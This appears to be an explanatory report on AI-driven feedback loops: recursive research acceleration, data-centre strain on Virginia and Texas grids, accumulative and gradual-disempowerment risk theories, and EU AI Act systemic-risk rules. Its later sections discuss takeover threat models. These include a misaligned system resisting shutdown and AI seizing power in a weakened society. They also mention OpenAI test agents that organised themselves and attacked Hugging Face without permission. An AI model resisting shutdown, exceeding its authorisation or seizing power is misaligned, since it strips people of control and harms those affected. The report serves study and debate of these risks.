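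The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The threefold figure covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below their 9% estimate. The available data therefore can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration with much confidence, but they don't prove that it has begun, since research effort may have grown faster too.

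With a return of 9% per point, the research loop alone has a gain of a little under 0.6. Better models may also bring in revenue that pays for more compute and data. If these economic effects add about 0.4, the total gain reaches 1 and the combined loops accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this contribution, and they expect the economic loops to be slower.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. According to its model, AI research can cross the threshold before progress visibly speeds up, and rapid progress can also have other causes, such as a large increase in spending. The speed of progress is therefore not a reliable sign of whether research has crossed the threshold.

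A loop's gain may not stay above 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 hours of compute, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process became instantaneous, training would still take 50 hours. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Researchers may also run short of good data or of compute for experiments. AI may also become much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at anything else.

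### How much of its own research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so errors in how a model rates its own contribution could affect the estimate.

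The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The two findings come from different companies and measure different things, so both may be right. Claude could lead many more tasks without speeding up the whole project if people still have to do the slowest part. How fast new models improve matters more for the research loop than who did the work.

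Anthropic warns in its filing that AI-assisted research could improve models' capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures for them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. A company could also use its models for safety research, but rivalry gives it a reason to use them mostly to develop its next product.

### What has slowed the loops so far?

BIS reports growing bottlenecks in advanced semiconductors, electricity and grid equipment. A data centre needs both processors and memory chips, so a shortage of either can delay it. But shortages can also add to the boom, because companies that fear missing out sign long contracts for future capacity. These companies still have to pay if demand is lower than expected.

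Public opposition has stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, and that companies had cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years. The five largest hyperscalers' two-year spending is more than ten times that amount, so opposition has probably moved or delayed more computing power than it has prevented.

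Higher borrowing costs and falling share prices made investors more cautious in October, and some companies postponed their share sales. Cheaper AI models could have a similar effect, because they make it harder for the leading companies to earn back what they have spent. But cheaper models could also attract so many new users that total demand for compute rises.

Regulation has done less to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their summer pauses themselves. But Cunningham and colleagues think the American government's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, makes political limits more likely than they once seemed. Even a modest delay in releasing a model would reduce the revenue available for the next one, which would slow progress if compute still matters.

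## How do data centres affect power grids, water and climate, and how does this return to AI?

AI chips need electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to be removed, often with water. Making the chips takes metals, energy and very pure water, and old servers become electronic waste. All of this is part of AI's direct environmental footprint.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this footprint from systemic environmental risk, which comes mainly from AI's role in the economy and infrastructure. The resulting harm affects the climate, wildlife, fresh water and the communities that depend on them. Because it spreads through feedback, it can be out of proportion to its cause, unequal in its effects and irreversible.

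### How much electricity and water?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. By November the agency expected 1,000 TWh, with AI-focused sites responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

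AI's present share is less certain. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the same IEA outlook, puts the rise in AI-focused sites' annual consumption at 350 TWh. If that consumption also triples by 2030, as the IEA projected in April, these sites now use about 175 TWh a year, a little over a third of the total, and will use about half. This is only a rough measure of AI's share, because AI-focused sites also do other work and ordinary data centres also run AI. Companies also disclose so little that the IEA relies partly on server shipments and satellite images of building sites.

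Data centres' emissions depend on how their electricity is generated. The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60% of data-centre electricity in the United States, coal about half in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union. It expects data centres' emissions to grow 70% by 2030, somewhat less than their electricity use. In its April projection, these emissions reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

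Water use varies even more from site to site. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) around the clock and sheds all its heat by evaporation would use about 3.6 million litres a day, roughly what 12,000 Americans use at home. Many sites use less because they cool with air or recirculate water in closed loops, though these methods can take more electricity. Using that much water strains local supplies much more in a drought than beside a large river.

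### From mechanism to harm

Schön and colleagues trace systemic risk through three levels. The first is structural conditions, such as market pressure, weak regulation and secrecy, which shape how companies develop and use AI. The second is mechanisms that amplify the harm, including rebound effects, where greater efficiency leads to more use, and path dependence, where past choices make it hard to change course. The third is the harm itself, such as exhausted resources, pollution or the loss of local knowledge.

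Oil and gas is one of their case studies, and a simplified example with invented numbers shows how the levels connect. Suppose an oil field would cost $70 a barrel to develop and run, but oil sells for $65, so nobody develops it. AI software then cuts the cost to $63 by helping engineers decide where to drill. Under pressure from competitors, a company opens the field and produces 10,000 barrels a day.

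Burning that oil releases about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Even if four-fifths of the oil replaces oil from other fields, about 300,000 tonnes of those emissions are additional. If the software uses 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, generating that electricity emits only about 4,000 tonnes, so an auditor who counted only those emissions would miss nearly all the harm. Path dependence then prolongs the harm, because once the company has paid for the wells, it may keep pumping at $40 a barrel, a price too low for it to have opened the field.

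Schön and colleagues interviewed two people for each case study and caution that the interviews illustrate the framework but do not establish how common the effects are. The software in this example could also find leaks or help a company close a field sooner.

### When efficiency raises demand

If each query uses half as much energy but the number of queries triples, total energy use rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Whether the efficiency gain caused the rise depends on how many queries people would have made without it. In the table, energy use before the change is 1.

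| Queries without the efficiency gain | Energy use without the gain | Energy use with it | Effect of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have tripled anyway | 3 | 1.5 | Halves energy use |
| Would have doubled | 2 | 1.5 | Saves a quarter, half of what engineers would have expected |
| Would have stayed the same | 1 | 1.5 | Raises energy use by half |

Only the last two rows contain a rebound, and it outweighs the saving only in the last one. Someone who sees just the 50% rise can't tell the three cases apart.

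Energy use also depends on the kind of query. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If every task became ten times more efficient, but one simple query in 100 was replaced by a task needing 1,000 times as much energy as the others, average energy per query would still rise by about 10%.

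Actual demand has grown in a similar way. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If each task took a tenth of the energy it had a year earlier, these centres did roughly 15 times as much work, although the large AI providers reported only about three times as many active users. Part of that work was training, but people also seem to be giving AI much heavier tasks. Cheaper computing and better models probably both encouraged this, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

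### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as tuning factory processes more precisely, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. Thirteen exajoules is about 3,600 TWh, several times what all data centres use. If the saved energy would have produced emissions at today's average rate per unit of energy, saving it would avoid about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly three times the emissions the IEA projects for data centres in 2035.

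This estimate assumes that companies overcome the barriers to using AI, which include a lack of digital skills, scattered data and old equipment that can't connect to a network. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that AI's energy use is growing faster than the use of AI for such savings. The IEA also calculates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. If companies adopted AI widely enough to achieve the full 3% saving, the rise in demand might also be near the top of that range, which could cancel the saving.

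The agency expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does. The savings don't necessarily require the largest data centres, since a model that controls a furnace may use far less compute than a chatbot with millions of users. Governments can therefore encourage the uses that save energy without accepting every new data centre.

### How data centres disconnected in Virginia

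Annual totals don't show how data centres behave when something goes wrong on the grid, which is a more immediate problem. According to the IEA, nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters, the best known of which is in Northern Virginia.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line there and caused a short circuit. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, reports that automatic switches cut the line off within a fraction of a second. They then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, as faults often do. It hadn't, so the area had six short voltage dips within 82 seconds, each to between 25% and 40% of normal.

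Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over instantly when voltage drops. After a single short dip, many return to the grid automatically. But some operators had also installed controls that counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at once. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, and most of it stayed off the grid for hours.

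Power stations were now producing more than customers used, so generators sped up and the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level because the lines were carrying less power while equipment that supports voltage under heavy load was still on. Operators turned off some of that equipment. Frequency returned to normal in about four minutes.

Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that the event involved 60 data centres and that the surge could have led to blackouts if operators had not intervened. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level, but it was concerned that larger losses would follow as data centres grew. The switches and the backup systems had worked as intended, so a test of either would have found nothing wrong. If the switches had waited more than a minute before the second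 round of reconnections, the first three dips would not have fallen within the same minute.

A much larger loss came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another Virginian line and about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other eastern states, called it the largest such event in its history. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

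This time, the first loss of load may have caused a second. According to PJM, data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the overall fall. If PJM's account is right, the loop gain was about 0.37, and it fell to zero in the next round as automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down. But the local utility's timeline shows that the damaged line reconnected and failed again 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, and the resulting voltage dips may have caused some of the second loss.

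Many data centres disconnect from the grid at the same time partly because they share common designs. Power Magazine reports that companies copied the same reference designs, with cautious settings, from one campus to the next, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and a server failure is very expensive. NERC counted two losses of demand above 1,000 MW in 2025 alone. None of these accounts includes AI's share of the lost demand. AI sites may add another difficulty, because their demand can repeatedly swing by more than half their capacity within a second.

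On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for such sites by the end of the year. NERC's draft would register sites of at least 50 MW that connect to high-voltage lines. The first standards will cover connections and the data engineers need to model a site's behaviour. NERC does not expect to add rules on how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting until 2027.

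### The Texas pause

In Texas, requests to connect data centres to the grid became a political problem before most of the data centres were built. By the summer of 2026, large customers had asked ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, for 474 gigawatts (GW) of power, and data centres made up about 90% of the requests. The grid's record peak demand was 91 GW, according to Power Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

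Residents often worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that buys another 2 TWh lowers the price to 8.3 cents if the grid has spare capacity. If the grid needs upgrades that cost $400 million a year and all customers share that cost, the price rises to 11.7 cents. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA has found no clear relationship so far between data-centre growth and electricity prices. Bills could still have risen in some places and fallen in others.

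On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, covering power, water, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbours. He complained that some companies had not answered an earlier state survey of their data centres' power and water use. ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more and postponed its first group study of large projects. On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits.

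Much of the queue would probably never have become real demand. A developer who expects a long wait has a reason to apply early and in several places, which lengthens the wait for everyone. A 2025 state law therefore makes developers disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and commit money before ERCOT studies a project. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer who withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained of its deposit. In September, ERCOT excluded projects totalling 302 GW from the first study and conditionally placed another 66 GW, still almost three-quarters of the state's record peak demand, in its top category.

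The pause did not cover data centres that generate their own power, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as a way round it. A rule meant to protect the grid can therefore shift the burden to the climate and to people who live near the generators, whose objections may lead to more restrictions. By August, developers across the United States had planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centres, but it was unclear how many they would build. In April, the IEA expected only 15–27 GW of onsite gas plants to power data centres worldwide by 2030, partly because turbines were scarce. A site powered this way also needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to be reliable.

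The state resumed environmental permits by 16 November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended, despite a widely shared story that it had. By 3 December, 95% of projects had answered the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT had asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but only six had indicated they would agree. The audit has therefore given regulators much better information than the public will see. Opposition continues, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres.

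### When AI runs the grid that runs AI

Grid operators can use AI to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and carry more power over existing lines. This software may run in data centres that need power from the grid, so the grid and the data centres can depend on each other.

Suppose a region's lines can safely carry 100 GW, and better software raises the limit to 105 GW. New data centres soon use the extra 5 GW. If the software fails at a time of peak demand, operators have to return to the old limit and cut off 5 GW of customers. Before the new data centres arrived, the same failure would not have cut off anyone. The software makes the grid more efficient, but once data centres use the added capacity, the grid has no slack to absorb a software failure.

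Water can create a similar dependence. A data centre may have two days of generator fuel but only eight hours of stored cooling water, so a power cut that stops the local water pumps could shut it down after eight hours. If the water company's control software runs in that data centre, the company could then lose the software it needs to restart the pumps.

These chains are hypothetical, and the events in Virginia did not follow them. The computers there kept running, but the systems that protected them disturbed the grid. Energy companies' dependence on AI is probably still limited, because the IEA finds that they have been slow to adopt it. Operators can also reduce the risk by keeping manual controls and running essential software at more than one site.

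Backup power can help the grid if operators know when data centres will use it. The 2025 Texas law lets ERCOT tell some large customers to switch to their own generators in an emergency, once regulators have defined what counts as an emergency. The data centres in Virginia also switched to backup power, but in Texas the grid operator would choose when. If supply is still too short for everyone, network companies must cut off new, non-critical large customers. The IEA also expects data centres to install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, which could absorb swings in demand if owners have a reason to make them available.

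### A reinforcing loop or a growing load?

Reinforcing feedback occurs only if AI's demand for electricity leads to more power supply and the new supply lets companies run AI they could not otherwise have run. Rising electricity use alone doesn't show that this is happening.

Some evidence supports the first step. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and investors now value turbine makers and some nuclear companies partly on the prospects of AI. But the IEA finds no such effect in the energy sector as a whole, because AI's demand is too small.

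The second step is slower because of bottlenecks in chips and grid equipment. The IEA's projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030 rose only from 945 TWh in its 2025 report to 1,000 TWh in November 2026, despite an enormous increase in spending on data centres. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as the data centres that need them. For now, the evidence fits fast growth in demand, limited by strong damping feedback, better than a runaway loop. That could change after 2030, when the IEA thinks investment in new factories and grids may allow demand to grow faster.

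Local limits may also slow AI less than they appear to. New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July 2026, but a developer who can't connect there or to ERCOT's grid in Texas may build in another state, or in one of the roughly 50 Texas counties that ERCOT doesn't serve.

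## Could these loops add up to a catastrophe?

People have so far recovered quickly from failures caused by interacting automated systems, such as the Flash Crash and the sudden disconnection of Virginia's data centres. But some researchers think such interactions could lead to an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His examples include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent dictatorship.

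A disaster could kill millions of people without meeting this definition. Anyone who argues that an existential catastrophe could happen therefore has to explain both how the harm could become so large and why people could not recover from it.

### Could small disruptions wear society down?

Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns an abrupt disaster caused by one superintelligent system, meaning a system far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk and proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis:

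1. AI causes many moderate disruptions, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and job losses.
2. These disruptions spread through economic, political and military systems and make one another worse.
3. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to repair it.
4. Once society is fragile enough, a modest shock can set off an irreversible collapse.

She concludes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if no single system is powerful enough to do so.

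The claim that damage weakens repair carries most of the weight, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI adds d points of damage a month on a scale from 0 to 100, and people repair a tenth of all existing damage each month. Damage then levels off at 10 × d and returns to that level after any shock. But if damage also slows repair, the equation becomes:

damage next month = damage + d − 0.1 × damage × (1 − damage ÷ 100)

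| New damage each month | Damage levels off at | Sudden shock that would cause collapse | Time to repair half of a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11 | 77 points | 9 months |
| 2 points | 28 | 45 points | 15 months |
| 2.4 points | 40 | 20 points | 34 months |
| 2.6 points | Never | None needed | – |

In the model, raising monthly damage from 2 points to 2.4 more than halves the shock that society can survive. Above 2.5 points, repair can never keep up. But the model leaves out learning, and people who have dealt with several cyberattacks may handle the next one better.

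Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis mostly with comparisons to other systems, such as climate tipping points and failures that spread through power grids. She acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedback loops and check the models against historical data and experiments.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, and disinformation has destroyed much of people's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars. But simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story doesn't show that accumulated damage can make a modest shock fatal. She also explains how the trouble spreads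 in much more detail than why the survivors could never rebuild.

### How could one harm make another worse?

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more detailed account of how damage could weaken repair. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Bales's argument has three premises: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their interactions will make the total much worse than the sum, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail.

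The argument doesn't start from a superintelligent AI. Bales assumes that at first many people and institutions share power, that change is slow enough for them to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. He then describes four ways in which AI could make society less able to respond to problems:

- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
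- Rich people could protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power would have less reason to act.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

The argument depends most on how strong these interactions are, which Bales doesn't measure. His evidence comes mainly from histories of inequality and social collapse, and from the pandemic. He notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far, and that a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. He mostly sets such benefits aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong, so his paper doesn't show whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

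Bales does give reasons why the harm might last. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could help a small group gain and keep power. Competition could also push people to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow goals, such as raising economic output even when that harms wellbeing. A society weakened in these ways might fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one could have prevented.

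### What if institutions no longer need people?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues examine the handover of decisions and work to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI will become cheaper or better in most of these roles, and institutions that keep using people will lose to competitors that don't.
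3. Institutions that need people less will serve them less, and people who lose influence in one area will find it harder to defend themselves in others.

They conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a coup or any AI system that seeks power.

People could lose influence over their government if it depends less on taxing their wages. If wage taxes provide 80% of its revenue, a strike by half the workforce cuts that revenue by up to 40% while it lasts. If taxes on AI companies later replace most of this money and wage taxes provide only 10%, the same strike cuts revenue by up to 5%.

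The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. Many governments that rely on oil revenue give their citizens little say, which offers some support for the claim, but political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but can vote. A defender of the argument could reply that workers still pay for those pensions, so nobody knows whether the spending would last if hardly anyone had a job.

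Whether AI will replace people in most roles is also uncertain. Bales points out that automation can increase demand for the remaining human tasks and create new ones. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research shows how quickly a company can delegate work to AI, but not that the company now serves people less well.

### Could separate services form a system that nobody controls?

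Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that some AI services from different companies could organise themselves into "megasystems" that pursue goals of their own. Companies are connecting more and more of these services to search engines, apps and one another, and groups of AI systems can behave in ways their designers didn't plan. Developers test and correct only their own products, and no company or government has authority over a whole megasystem. Schneider concludes that people could lose control of one even if each developer keeps its own product in order.

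Schneider also thinks it would be hard to tell where a megasystem begins and ends. A single app can pass data to several networks, some of them secret, so even experts may not know which systems are influencing its users.

The claim that connected services could become a whole with its own goals has the least evidence. Schneider's main example is a game of hide-and-seek in which two teams of AI programs learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. Their unplanned tactics are surprising, but OpenAI built both teams and trained them to win the game. That is very different from rival companies' products forming a system that none of their owners wanted.

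The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, because the agents organised themselves without permission. But they all belonged to one company, and Hugging Face cut off their access. Moltbook's agents had many owners, but they rarely even held conversations.

In an interview with the writer Eric Markowitz, Schneider called losing control of a megasystem "far more plausible than a single AI going rogue". She did not estimate the probability of either.

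### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have large effects, but only as people and organisations change how they work. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that electricity's effect on productivity similarly depended on companies reorganising their factories.

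In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that this will take decades. He writes that there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks but "we're on track". If change is that slow, people can find and fix most problems as they arise. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, their essay implies that laws passed now to prevent such catastrophes would target the wrong problems.

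*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay of that name, lists four kinds of resilience measure: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and political skills that defences require, those that help however AI develops, and those that make sense only if people stay in control of it.

Slow adoption is a good answer to Kasirzadeh and Bales because it gives people time to repair damage before more occurs. It is a weaker answer to gradual disempowerment, which could also take decades and might be harder to resist because no single step seems worth fighting. It does little against harm that needs only a few users or a single company. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so slow adoption in the rest of the economy made no difference.

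*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises Narayanan and Kapoor on similar grounds and treats biological threats as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that events have refuted, or soon will refute, some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. But its author thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

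### Will people push back in time?

People often respond to harm in ways that prevent more of it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. American regulators ordered new standards for data centres after large numbers of them had disconnected from the grid. These responses count against any scenario in which damage builds up and nobody acts.

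But these responses can be weak or interfere with one another. Platformer describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. It also reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, because the American government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. The government probably meant these limits to hinder attackers.

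Competition can weaken restraint too. Months before the summer's incidents, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. On Bales's view, people can also respond well to one emergency and still be too exhausted to deal with the tenth.

### Can any evidence refute these scenarios?

A critic might object that nothing could count against a warning that AI "could" cause collapse at some unknown time. Another year without a catastrophe and a year full of small incidents would both fit the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh makes no prediction about timing and leaves others to work out where the critical thresholds lie. Schneider expects a planet-wide megasystem within five to ten years, but this prediction is difficult to check. She says one might already exist, and that its hidden capacities make this hard to determine.

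Kasirzadeh replies that the problem's complexity is a reason to monitor it more closely, and she proposes tracking early warning signs and running simulations. Bales replies that he is offering a possibility to investigate, not a forecast. Both replies are reasonable, but an untested possibility is weak support for costly action. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection to numerical estimates of AI risk. They point out that insurers base their prices on records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

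Their own view shares some of this difficulty, because effects "over decades" are also hard to test this year. But they have also made shorter-term predictions that can turn out wrong, and their critics can argue that some have.

Researchers can test the individual steps of these arguments much sooner than their conclusions. In the simple model above, for example, recovery from small shocks slows well before collapse. If hospitals or power companies took longer each year to recover from similar attacks, that would support the accumulative hypothesis. Steady or faster recovery, despite wider use of AI, would count against it.

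### Is one powerful system the greater danger?

Other critics accept that AI could cause an existential catastrophe but think a single misaligned system, whose goals conflict with human interests, is the more likely cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it make more paperclips. The argument assumes that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that the system is capable enough to overcome human resistance.

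It is simpler to explain why people could not recover from a hostile superintelligence, because it could anticipate and block their attempts. Blackouts and market crashes don't plan ahead, so people can repair the damage. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but it gives little reason to think the world couldn't recover from one.

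The case for catastrophe from a single system also has a large gap, because nobody has built a superintelligence with the power to take over. Self-sustaining AI research could bring one closer, but the evidence doesn't show that it has begun. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were individually capable and worked together. A University of Sydney commentary calls the attack a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and rejects the idea that it was a sign of superintelligence.

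The two dangers may also increase each other. Bales argues that a less capable AI system could seize power in a society that had already handed most of its decisions to AI. He compares this with the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which some historians think were easier where power was already concentrated. If he is right, protecting institutions would also reduce the risk of a single system seizing power.

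### What separates the two sides?

Much of the disagreement is about whether serious shocks will arrive together. In the model above, with 2 points of new damage a month, five shocks of 10 points each would raise damage to about 57 before it fell back, if they came a year apart. If all five came at once, damage would reach 78 and keep rising. Shared models and cloud services make simultaneous failures more likely. But many of the harms Bales lists, such as inequality and distrust, develop at different speeds and in different countries.

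The sides also disagree about whether people can repair damage faster than AI causes it. The failures of 2026 are evidence for the optimists' view, but most of them were technical. Engineers can reconnect a data centre in minutes, whereas a government may need years to regain public trust, and a profession that has stopped training people may need a generation to recover its skills.

Finally, they disagree about whether the losses could be permanent. Concentrated power is a more convincing route to permanent harm than a blackout or a crash, because the people who gain power can use it to stay in power. The arguments of Bales and of Kulveit and colleagues are therefore stronger on this point than Kasirzadeh's story of 2040. Even so, many dictatorships that seemed permanent have fallen, and it is uncertain how far AI would change that.

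The table gives observations that would strengthen or weaken each view.

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | Recovery from similar disruptions takes longer each year | Recovery stays fast as AI use and incidents increase |
| Polycrisis | Places hit by one AI harm cope worse with unrelated ones | One harm regularly leads to reforms that reduce others |
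| Gradual disempowerment | Governments that depend less on workers' taxes respond less to voters | Rights and public services survive where AI has replaced much human work |
| Megasystems | Rival companies' services act together in ways no owner chose, and no owner can stop them | Investigators can trace such behaviour to particular systems, and their owners can stop it |
| Normal technology | Organisations adopt AI slowly in critical work and fix problems as they appear | AI causes severe, lasting harm before institutions can adapt |
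| One misaligned system | A capable system resists shutdown and defeats its developer's attempts to regain control | Much more capable systems keep to their authorised tasks, even when they can't tell that they are being tested |

Some of this evidence could arrive too late to be useful. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether they would see it before the harm became permanent. Recovery times are available after every major outage, but clear proof of gradual disempowerment might come only after people had lost the influence to reverse it.

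## What do present laws cover, and what do they miss?

Two European Union laws require companies to manage "systemic risks" from digital technology. The AI Act applies this requirement to advanced AI models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies it to very large online platforms and search engines. Both laws assign duties to each company separately, so neither deals easily with harm that arises between companies. Financial regulators have gone further, at least for suppliers that many banks share.

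### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU modelled the AI Act on its product-safety laws, which place duties on whoever sells a product. The Act's main rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. These models can do many tasks and fit into many products. This history helps explain why the Act attaches systemic risk to a model. The law can place duties on a model's provider, the company that developed it and put it on the market, but nobody sells the connection between two models.

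Two definitions determine what counts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces their current wording:

- High-impact capabilities, in Article 3(64), are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- Systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, which runs from a model's developer to the companies that build products with it and the people who use them.

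Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to come from what a model can do, whereas in banking even a firm with an ordinary business can pose a systemic risk because of who has lent to it.

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common estimate of this number is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The same model trained on 15 trillion tokens would stay below the threshold, even if hospitals and power companies across Europe relied on it.

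The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and in doing so may consider how many users the model has and which tools it can use. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. However, no test in the Act measures how strongly the services that use a model depend on one another.

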